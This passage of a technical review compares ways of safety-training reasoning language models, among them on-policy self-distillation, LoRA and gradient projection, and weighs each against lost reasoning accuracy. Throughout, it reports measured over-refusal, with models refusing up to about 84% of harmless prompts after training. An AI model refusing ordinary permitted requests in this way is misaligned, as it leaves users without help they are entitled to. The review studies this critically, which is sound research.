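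Stored text can cause drift even when the model wrote it without help. Suppose a model continues a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time. A stored response contains only one of these words, and SFT makes that word more probable. These changes would cancel out over many fresh samples, but not fully when a developer trains on one fixed set several times.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

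On-policy training draws new responses from the model as it changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this protects earlier abilities. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with SFT or GRPO, and tracked its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of training settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while the SFT models lost much more, especially when they learned mathematics. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

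Their explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many correct answers. They illustrated this with a small network trained to label handwritten digits and scored only on whether its answer is correctly odd or even, so any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 50% on "4", 10% on "8" and 40% on odd digits. Removing the odd answers and keeping the ratio of the others gives 83% and 17%, at a KL divergence of 0.51 from the starting point. Training on a dataset that labels the picture "8", which is equally correct, moves the network to a divergence of 2.30.

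Shenfeld and colleagues proved that on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one. This policy is the filtered distribution in ThinkSafe's theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof assumes that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which may not be true of a real network.

In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

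Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples and learns from wrong answers. To find out which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested an on-policy method that trained only on the model's correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The reduction therefore comes from training on the model's own samples.

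Fixed data can protect old abilities as well as on-policy training does if it leads the model to a nearby solution. When the researchers calculated the closest correct labels for the small network and ran SFT on them, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. On-policy training is one way to find a nearby solution, and other ways should work too.

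If this carries over to refusals, on-policy safety training should reduce reasoning ability less than SFT does, and on-policy reasoning training should weaken safety less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* did not test either prediction.

### How OPSA works

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) applies on-policy training to refusals. Its method, OPSA, starts with two identical copies of a reasoning model and trains one, the student, while keeping the other, the teacher, frozen.

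The student receives a prompt and writes a response as it normally would. The teacher receives the same prompt with an instruction in front of it. For a harmful prompt the instruction demands a refusal, and for a harmless one it asks for a helpful, direct answer. The teacher doesn't write a response of its own. Instead, it processes the student's response and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

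$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the instruction, $y$ the student's response, $p_T$ the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. In the main runs, Fu and colleagues averaged this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. The student never receives the instruction, so it has to learn to refuse without it. The student then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

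Suppose the student would open its response to a harmful prompt with a compliant word 70% of the time and a refusing word 30% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 5% and 95%. The divergence at that position is 0.96, which pushes the student strongly toward refusal. Later in the response, both might give "so" 60% and "thus" 40%. The divergence there is zero, so the student doesn't change, whereas SFT would push it toward whichever word was in the stored response.

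On 500 harmful prompts, the divergence between the teacher and an untrained Qwen3-0.6B peaked within the first 10 tokens of the response and faded after about 30. It was also high at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". This suggests that safety training could take little compute because a model may only need to change how it begins its responses to harmful prompts.

Fu and colleagues also found that more of this divergence remained after ThinkSafe training than after OPSA. The comparison favors OPSA because OPSA trains the student to match this particular teacher and ThinkSafe does not.

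### Choosing the teacher's instruction

The teacher is useful only if its instruction makes it safer than the student. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. They chose an instruction that says the model's "only allowed action is to refuse" and forbids partial answers. Its flip rate was 78% for Qwen3-0.6B, 66% for Qwen3-1.7B and 54% for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model.

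They then trained these three models with each of three instructions. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers. Three instructions would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across three models is reasonable but not strong evidence.

The paper's detailed results show a matching increase in over-refusal, although the paper reports none. On WildBenign, the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen3-1.7B refused almost nothing after training with the weakest instruction, 9% of prompts with the middle one and 19% with the strongest. The flip rate covers only harmful prompts, so a developer can't use it to detect over-refusal.

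### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe and with no safety training

Fu and colleagues trained five models with OPSA and with their own version of ThinkSafe, using the SafeChain prompts for both. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. OPSA beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 points on reasoning.

A comparison with the original models is less favorable. The table gives the average of all five reasoning tests and the average of only GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, without the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP.

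| | Five tests, untouched | Five tests, OPSA | Three tests, untouched | Three tests, ThinkSafe | Three tests, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 67.8 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.0 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Qwen3-8B's average over all five tests rose from 84.04% to 86.58%, which looks like a negative tax. The whole gain came from the two programming tests, HumanEval (82.9% to 93.3%) and MBPP (86.0% to 91.5%). SafeChain training also raised the same model's HumanEval score, to 92.7%, but lowered its scores on the other four tests by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

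The programming tests used a repetition penalty, which makes a token less probable once it has appeared. Programs and long chains of thought have to repeat many tokens, so the penalty probably lowered the model's score before safety training. Safety training may have reduced this effect, for example by shortening the model's thinking.

On the other three tests, all five models lost accuracy. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3 models lost 5.8, 2.6 and 1.1 points, and the DeepSeek models lost 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest losses could be noise, but five losses out of five would be unusual if OPSA did not reduce accuracy. The Qwen3 results fit Young's prediction that the loss shrinks as models get wider, but the DeepSeek results don't, since the 1.5B model lost less than the 8B one.

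OPSA still lost less than ThinkSafe on these tests, an average of 2.1 points against 4.4. Much of the difference comes from GPQA, where Qwen3-0.6B scored 19.7% after ThinkSafe training. Guessing would score 25% because GPQA questions have four options, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

ThinkSafe also lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by more than nine points here, compared with one point on a similar set of tests in its own paper. The original runs used LoRA, while Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, so OPSA's advantage might be smaller if both methods used LoRA.

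Fu and colleagues credit the gains to on-policy training, but OPSA also replaces stored words with the teacher's full set of probabilities. Training on stored responses with those probabilities would separate the two effects.

Over-refusal rose in every model. Qwen3-1.7B originally refused none of the WildBenign prompts, but it refused 20.8% after OPSA and 7.6% after ThinkSafe. The other four models refused 8% to 11% after OPSA, which was less than after ThinkSafe but well above their starting rates of at most 0.5%.

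The researchers also tested four kinds of jailbreak on each of the five models. The average attack success rate was lower with OPSA than with ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against the jailbreak that adapts most to the model's replies.

### A rerun by another team

Liu, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) reran OPSA and several other methods in *EOPSA* while developing a rival method. Their reasoning average covers MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, each run three times. The last two columns are averages across the three models. All figures are percentages.

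| | Reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning, Qwen3-4B | Reasoning, DeepSeek 7B | Safe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 62.8 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| STAR-1 | 57.3 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 91.0 | 21.7 |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 60.0 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 88.1 | 9.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 60.3 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 81.0 | 3.2 |
| OPSA | 59.9 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 92.9 | 9.9 |
| EOPSA | 61.7 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 95.1 | 9.0 |

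OPSA again made the models much safer than ThinkSafe did, but its advantage in reasoning disappeared on both Qwen3 models. GRPO is also on-policy, and it lowered both Qwen3 models' reasoning scores by about 2.8 points, so sampling from the current model doesn't guarantee a small loss in reasoning.

The rerun also supports the suspicion about the programming scores. Liu and colleagues measured the untouched Qwen3-1.7B at 86.4% on HumanEval, compared with 70.7% in Fu and colleagues' measurement. OPSA lowered the score by 2.8 points in the rerun but had raised it by 6.1 points in the original.

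Liu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this kind of training. At first the student often writes unsafe text, and the teacher has to continue from it. The longer the unsafe text, the less often the teacher can steer the response back to safety, so the later part of a long response can teach the student the wrong thing.

The instruction also changes the teacher's style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and roughly half of the divergence at those tokens came from differences unrelated to safety, such as punctuation and word choice. A student that learns all of these differences changes its general writing style as well as its refusals.

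EOPSA starts with short responses and lengthens them as the teacher becomes able to rescue longer ones. It trains only on tokens where the teacher's preferred word moves the response toward caution or refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, that was about 7 tokens per response, compared with about 800 for OPSA. Final reasoning scores were within 1.1 points of the original model's in all three cases, which is close to the variation between runs.

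This nearly refutes the claim that making a finished reasoning model safer must weaken its reasoning. But the models also refused 6% to 15% of harmless prompts, up from at most 1.4%. And Liu and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint of each run, which could inflate the scores.

### When a model is a poor teacher for itself

Kim and colleagues found that on-policy training can also damage reasoning if the teacher is given too much information. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on its own responses, with a frozen teacher that had the correct solution in its prompt. AIME 2024 accuracy fell by about 40%, whereas GRPO on the same problems raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the chain of thought from the solution in the teacher's prompt reduced the damage.

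To test whether the loss of expressed doubt was a cause, they ran GRPO again with a penalty on ten words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with the self-taught model. The penalty may also have cut useful reasoning that followed those words, so the test doesn't show that losing the expressions of doubt itself lowered accuracy.

With 128 or fewer training problems, the self-taught model learned the training set quickly and wrote much shorter answers, but it did worse on unfamiliar competition problems. With GRPO, results on unfamiliar problems improved steadily as the training set grew.

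OPSA's teacher receives an instruction rather than a solution, which gives it much less of an advantage on harmless prompts. But the instruction for those prompts is to respond "directly", which could discourage long thinking and might explain part of the remaining loss. Fu and colleagues did not report response lengths on the reasoning tests.

They suggest updating the teacher during training as a future improvement, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest this could backfire. When they slowly updated the teacher toward the student, responses shrank faster and accuracy fell further, because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher.

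### Reinforcement learning for safety

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on the same STAR-1 prompts. SFT trained the model on STAR-1's stored responses. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored them. Safety scores run from 0 to 1, and the other scores are percentages.

| | Safety, AttaQ | Safety, AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
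|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safer model in both cases. Neither it nor SFT on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning average, although Jia and colleagues present reinforcement learning as an escape from the trade-off that SFT causes. After SFT, the average stayed at 54.5% for the DeepSeek model and rose from 67.7% to 68.1% for Qwen3-8B. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Jia and colleagues used a tenth of the SFT learning rate in the original safety-tax experiment, which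 may be why SFT did so little damage to reasoning.

They also measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about its next word after "wait", "hmm" and similar words. On competition problems, uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They linked the larger fall to weaker reasoning, yet the SFT model's AIME scores had not fallen.

The study does not measure over-refusal, and AIR-Bench gives higher scores to models that refuse more often. Some of the safety gain could therefore come from the model refusing too much.

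### Whether reinforcement learning on reasoning preserves safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon, covers the reverse direction. Besides its proof that a reward unconnected with safety leaves refusals unchanged, the paper gives a worst-case limit for rewards that are connected with it. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one, the share of safe responses to a prompt can change by at most

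$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}=\sqrt{\sum_r\frac{(\pi(r)-\pi_0(r))^2}{\pi_0(r)}}$$

The limit is loose. If training lowers a refusal rate by 13 points, from 90% to 77%, the formula allows a change of about 43 points. The limit also depends on how much the model's outputs have changed on harmful prompts, but a KL penalty during math training applies only to math prompts.

The penalty in these experiments was very weak, with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001 or 0.0001. In the paper's formula for the best policy, the weight on a rewarded response is $\exp(1/\beta)$, so at these values even a small consistent reward for complying would eliminate refusals. The theory's protection therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the reward is unrelated to harm.

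The experiments tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. SFT on reasoning raised the average rate of harmful answers by 24.75 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2 points. Changing the algorithm, the model size or the task (code instead of math) made little difference.

But the two kinds of training did not improve reasoning equally. The table shows some individual models, with the rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts. All figures are percentages.

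| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B chat model | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model | 64.6 | 0.3 | 26.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 15.6 | 28.2 |

The 32B chat model solved three more MATH500 problems and one more AIME problem after reinforcement learning, compared with at least 50 and 12 more after SFT. The comparison therefore can't show that reinforcement learning would still be safe if it improved reasoning as much as SFT did.

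Even with so little improvement, the 32B model's rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose by 5.8 points, nearly four times the standard error. It did not clearly rise on the other four sets. The average across all the reinforcement-learning runs doesn't show this increase, because the rate fell sharply in a math-specialized base model that started at 62.6%.

Reasoning clearly improved only in the base models, which had no trained refusals to lose. The chat models had been trained to refuse, and their reported math scores barely changed. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can harm safety much less than SFT does, but it includes no safe chat model that became a strong reasoner and stayed safe.

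The 2026 audit *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* reports broader damage after GRPO-style training. On ordinary prompts, with no attempt to provoke bad behavior through the system prompt, the results were as follows, in percent:

| | Chat models | GRPO | SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 4.9 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 15.8 | 82.7 | 32.0 |

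The GRPO models were worse than the chat models on all three measures, especially stereotypes. This doesn't directly contradict the Amazon study, which measured compliance with harmful requests. The audit's most striking safety result, a fall from 80% to 20% on such requests, comes only from distilled models.

The audit's GRPO group is also a poor test of reinforcement learning alone. One of its three models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, so the comparison with a chat model includes the effects of distillation. On the toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's KL divergence from the chat model was about 346, and the distilled model's was about 357. Most of DeepScaleR's distance from the chat model may therefore come from the earlier distillation.

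The audit proposes KL divergence as a warning sign for this kind of damage, and the SFT model did have the largest divergence, while its group had the highest average toxicity. But the distilled model diverged slightly more than DeepScaleR on the toxicity prompts, even though the distilled group's average toxicity was 11 points lower than the GRPO group's. The divergence is also summed over every token, so a model that writes long chains of thought will score high even if each word is only slightly less typical of the chat model.

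## Limiting which weights and directions the safety update can change

A developer can restrict the safety update itself instead of changing the training text. The idea is that refusal needs only a small change, because reasoning models already recognize most harmful requests. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it may alter many that reasoning depends on, with no benefit to safety. A more restricted update should make the model about as safe while harming its reasoning less.

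### Safety training with LoRA

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this on DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 14B models. They trained each model on DirectRefusal, either updating all the weights for five epochs or using LoRA for ten. Both methods used the learning rate from the original safety-tax experiment. In the main LoRA runs, the update had rank 1 and applied only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

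They also measured how many directions the full update was spread across, using its stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\max_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of the update along each of its separate directions. An update with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50, and a rank-1 LoRA update has a stable rank of 1. The fully fine-tuned 14B model's update had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

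Full fine-tuning made the 7B and 14B models safe on StrongREJECT but lowered their accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and two programming tests. With LoRA, the best 7B checkpoints were about 3 percentage points less safe than the fully fine-tuned model, but they beat the original model on every reasoning test. The 14B model became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but lost a little accuracy on every test.

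The 7B result probably looks better than it should, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a checkpoint after each of the ten epochs and picked the best ones by their test scores. The loss in the 14B model suggests that LoRA reduced the trade-off between safety and reasoning without removing it.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the update's rank from the effect of its size. Full fine-tuning often needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, so it might have done less damage at a lower rate. But a lower rate is unlikely to prevent all of the damage, because Zhang, Loye and colleagues' models still lost about 9 points of reasoning accuracy from training on fixed refusals at a tenth of this rate.

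Some of the damage from full fine-tuning was over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming problems unless the test setup began the answer for it. LoRA may have preserved programming scores partly by preventing these refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test whether the LoRA models refused other harmless requests.

### Ranks, layers and overlap with the original weights

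Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the rank of the LoRA update on the 14B model. Reasoning accuracy generally fell as the rank increased, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8. Safety also fell between ranks 4 and 64, which is surprising because a higher rank gives the update more freedom. The cause may be the scaling factor. LoRA multiplies its update by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank, and they kept $\alpha$ at 16. The factor was 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64, so the higher-rank models may have learned refusal more slowly.

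Each MLP layer contains three weight matrices. Training only the up projection, which expands the token's representation, worked as well as training all three, and better on the programming tests. At rank 1, this means training about 900,000 numbers for a model with 14 billion weights. When the update was further limited to 16 of the 48 layers, the middle layers worked best. Updating layers 17–32 matched updating all the layers on AIME and GPQA and did slightly worse on programming, while updating earlier or later blocks of 16 gave a clearly worse trade-off.

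To find out why LoRA does less damage, one study compared the LoRA and full fine-tuning updates with the model's original weights. On four measures, the LoRA update overlapped less with those weights in most parts of the network, but the difference was sometimes small.

If this overlap caused the loss of reasoning, removing it should have helped. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this by deleting the parts of a finished LoRA update that lay along the strongest directions of the original weights. The best version improved the trade-off on AIME and GPQA, improved it slightly on one programming test, and worsened it slightly on the other. Overlap is therefore at most a partial explanation. The original weights also store everything else the model has learned, so an update that overlaps with them need not interfere with reasoning.

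### LoRA in the ThinkSafe baselines

*ThinkSafe* used LoRA for all its runs, including a DirectRefusal baseline on seven reasoning models. It applied rank-32 updates to two of the matrices in each attention layer and did not update the MLP layers. The table shows the average reasoning score over four tests, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, and the rate of over-refusal on XSTest, all as percentages.

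| | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Harmful before | Harmful after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 52.7 | 38.5 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 38.2 | 33.1 | 0.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 35.1 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
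| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 52.3 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 52.3 | 32.4 | 0.4 | 50.0 |

Qwen3-1.7B lost only 0.9 points of reasoning accuracy with LoRA (64.87% to 63.98%), compared with 30.9 points for s1.1-32B after full fine-tuning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models, the amount of data and the learning rates differed. The LoRA runs also changed behavior less, which would likely make the accuracy loss smaller. Qwen3-1.7B still gave harmful answers to 38.5% of HarmBench prompts, whereas s1.1-32B's rate on BeaverTails fell to 0.8%.

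Even with LoRA, DeepSeek 8B lost 4.7 points and Qwen3-0.6B lost 4.3. Qwen3-8B's gain came from GPQA. Its score on that benchmark rose by 7 to 11 points after every kind of safety training in the study, so its original score was probably too low.

The bigger failure is over-refusal. After training, Qwen3-1.7B refused 61.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Restricting the update preserved the model's mathematical ability, but the model could not learn to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones because that distinction was missing from the training data.

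LoRA's low rank limits how many directions an update has, but not how far the model moves along them or whether reasoning needs them. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen2.5 7B chat model on refusals and then with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one stored response over another. Their LoRA run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate they used when training all the weights. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 64.3% to 29.4%, compared with 51.9% after training all the weights. Its GPQA score fell from 34.2% to 21.0%, which is below chance.

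### Removing the part of the update that hurts reasoning

Gradient projection limits the update to deliberately chosen directions. Suppose a model has two weights. Safety rises fastest when an update changes them in the proportion $g=(4,-3)$, and reasoning depends only on the second weight, so the reasoning direction is $\hat{c}=(0,1)$.

A step of $0.1g=(0.4,-0.3)$ raises safety by $4(0.4)+(-3)(-0.3)=2.5$ and lowers reasoning by 0.3. Projection subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $\hat{c}$:

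$$\tilde{g}=g-(g\cdot\hat{c})\,\hat{c}=(4,-3)+3\,(0,1)=(4,0)$$

The step is now $(0.4,0)$, which raises safety by 1.6 and leaves reasoning unchanged. Lengthening it to match the original step raises the safety gain to 2.0, which is 80% of the original 2.5. This result is the point on Young's frontier where capability stays fixed.

To protect several directions, the developer puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and computes $\tilde{g}=g-UU^\top g$.

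If the safety gradient had been $(0,-5)$, directly opposed to reasoning, projection would have left nothing. The safety gain left after projection therefore indicates how severe the conflict is near the starting model. If a projected update makes the model nearly as safe as an unrestricted update would, with almost no loss of reasoning, safety and reasoning are separable near that model. Smaller safety gains mean the conflict is real, at least for that safety objective. But protecting too many directions would block safety training even without a conflict.

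Projection also removes the part of a safety update that would have improved reasoning. With $g=(4,3)$, an ordinary step would raise reasoning by 0.3, but the projected step is still $(0.4,0)$. Both methods below therefore give up any direct benefit that safety training might have for the protected skills. *SAVeR²* also uses projection, as part of training safety and reasoning together.

### NSPO: protecting a layer's inputs

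Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, find the protected directions from the model's activations. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives while the model processes ordinary text. If the safety update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

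$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer's output on that text doesn't change at all.

Their method, NSPO, records these inputs on 1,000 general, mathematics and programming examples. It computes the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$, which are the directions in which the inputs vary, and protects those with eigenvalues above 0.0005. It then runs GRPO with a safety reward from Llama Guard, removing the protected directions from each gradient. The training data is 11,000 safety prompts, with no general tasks.

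This restriction could have left too little room for the model to learn safety, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts produce activations in largely the same directions. But the two chat models that Niu and colleagues trained had enough room. All figures are percentages.

| | Llama 3 8B before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
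| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Qwen lost essentially nothing. Llama's clearest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model. That drop is more than twice its standard error. Llama also lost 0.7 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge.

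These models were already fairly safe, so they needed less change than a reasoning model that answers half of harmful requests. None of the seven safety tests measured over-refusal, which could also have caused the AlpacaEval loss.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with ordinary GRPO on the Qwen model. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the model safe but clearly reduced its other abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO avoided both problems, as one would expect if the direction of the update matters more than its size. But the paper gives the penalty's coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it isn't clear how strong the penalty was.

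Protecting more directions, by computing the projection from 2,048 examples instead of 512, raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.6% to 1.2% on one test and from 0.3% to 1.0% on another, but lowered it on two others. All these rates are below the starting model's, so any remaining conflict between safety and reasoning on this kind of prompt is small.

### OGPSA: protecting gradients

Sun and colleagues protect far fewer directions, only two in a model with more than 7 billion weights. Their method, OGPSA, computes the gradient of the model's loss on 200 examples of helpful answers and on 200 examples of truthful ones. It removes the components along these two gradients from each safety gradient, and recomputes the two gradients every 30 steps during SFT or every 5 steps during DPO.

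The table shows results for SFT followed by DPO, again on chat models. "Averaged" models are made by averaging the weights from before and after safety training, which shrinks the whole update without changing its direction. The StrongREJECT column shows a safety score under two jailbreaks, and higher is better. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately confusing text.

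| | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU | GPQA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 34.2 | 77.6 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Averaged | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 31.1 | 72.3 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 31.3 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 22.9 | 46.3 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
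| Averaged | 83.3 | 62.1 | 1.0 | 70.2 | 24.9 | 43.7 |
| OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 43.7 |

On Qwen, OGPSA restored nearly all of the IFEval loss without reducing safety. Averaging restored most of it but lowered safety by 22 points, so OGPSA must do more than make the update smaller. Qwen still lost 2.9 points each on MMLU and GPQA and 5.2 on AdvGLUE.

The conflict looks more real on Llama. OGPSA recovered only 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, and safety fell by 5 points. When Sun and colleagues used DPO alone, OGPSA raised Llama's IFEval score from 41.2% to 63.8%, but its safety score fell from 97.7 to 85.9.

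Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This average exaggerates the benefit because it uses relative changes. Qwen's SimpleQA score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

It is also unclear what the two directions protect. In another SFT run on Qwen, the researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 grade-school math problems. The SimpleQA score recovered from 0.8% to 3.4%, almost as much as with the truthful answers, and safety did not fall. Math problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the protected direction may reflect something general, such as a tendency to give an answer.

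AIME 2024 accuracy in the same run was 11.0%, compared with 8.8% after ordinary SFT. Sun and colleagues don't report the original model's AIME score, so we can't tell whether any loss in accuracy remained. They also used only the harmful half of XSTest, so they didn't measure over-refusal.

### Whether the protection lasts over many steps

A gradient describes how a skill responds to a very small change in the weights, so removing its direction from the safety update protects the skill for one small step. Training takes hundreds of steps, and the directions that affect the skill can change along the way. Springer and colleagues' instability result raises the same problem for methods that protect refusals with a fixed projection.

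Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero, and that its safety is $x$ and its reasoning is $y-x^2/2$. At the start, the gradient of reasoning points only along $y$, so a projection computed there allows any movement along $x$. Moving $x$ to 1 then lowers reasoning by 0.5. If the developer recomputes the projection at every step, each update after the first also raises $y$ to compensate, and a step of size $h$ along $x$ lowers reasoning by only $h^2/2$. Ten steps of 0.1 lower it by 0.05 in total, and a hundred steps of 0.01 lower it by 0.005. The projection can therefore keep protecting reasoning if the developer recomputes it often enough and a path that preserves reasoning exists.

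In the OGPSA experiments, Sun and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen for about 230 steps. When they computed the protected directions only at the start, the model scored 58.0% on IFEval and 1.0% on SimpleQA, barely above the 57.3% and 0.8% it scored without any projection. Recomputing the directions every 30 steps raised these scores to 63.0% and 3.6%. MMLU was about the same either way. Sun and colleagues describe their guarantee as local, and it applies only to the skills in the reference data.

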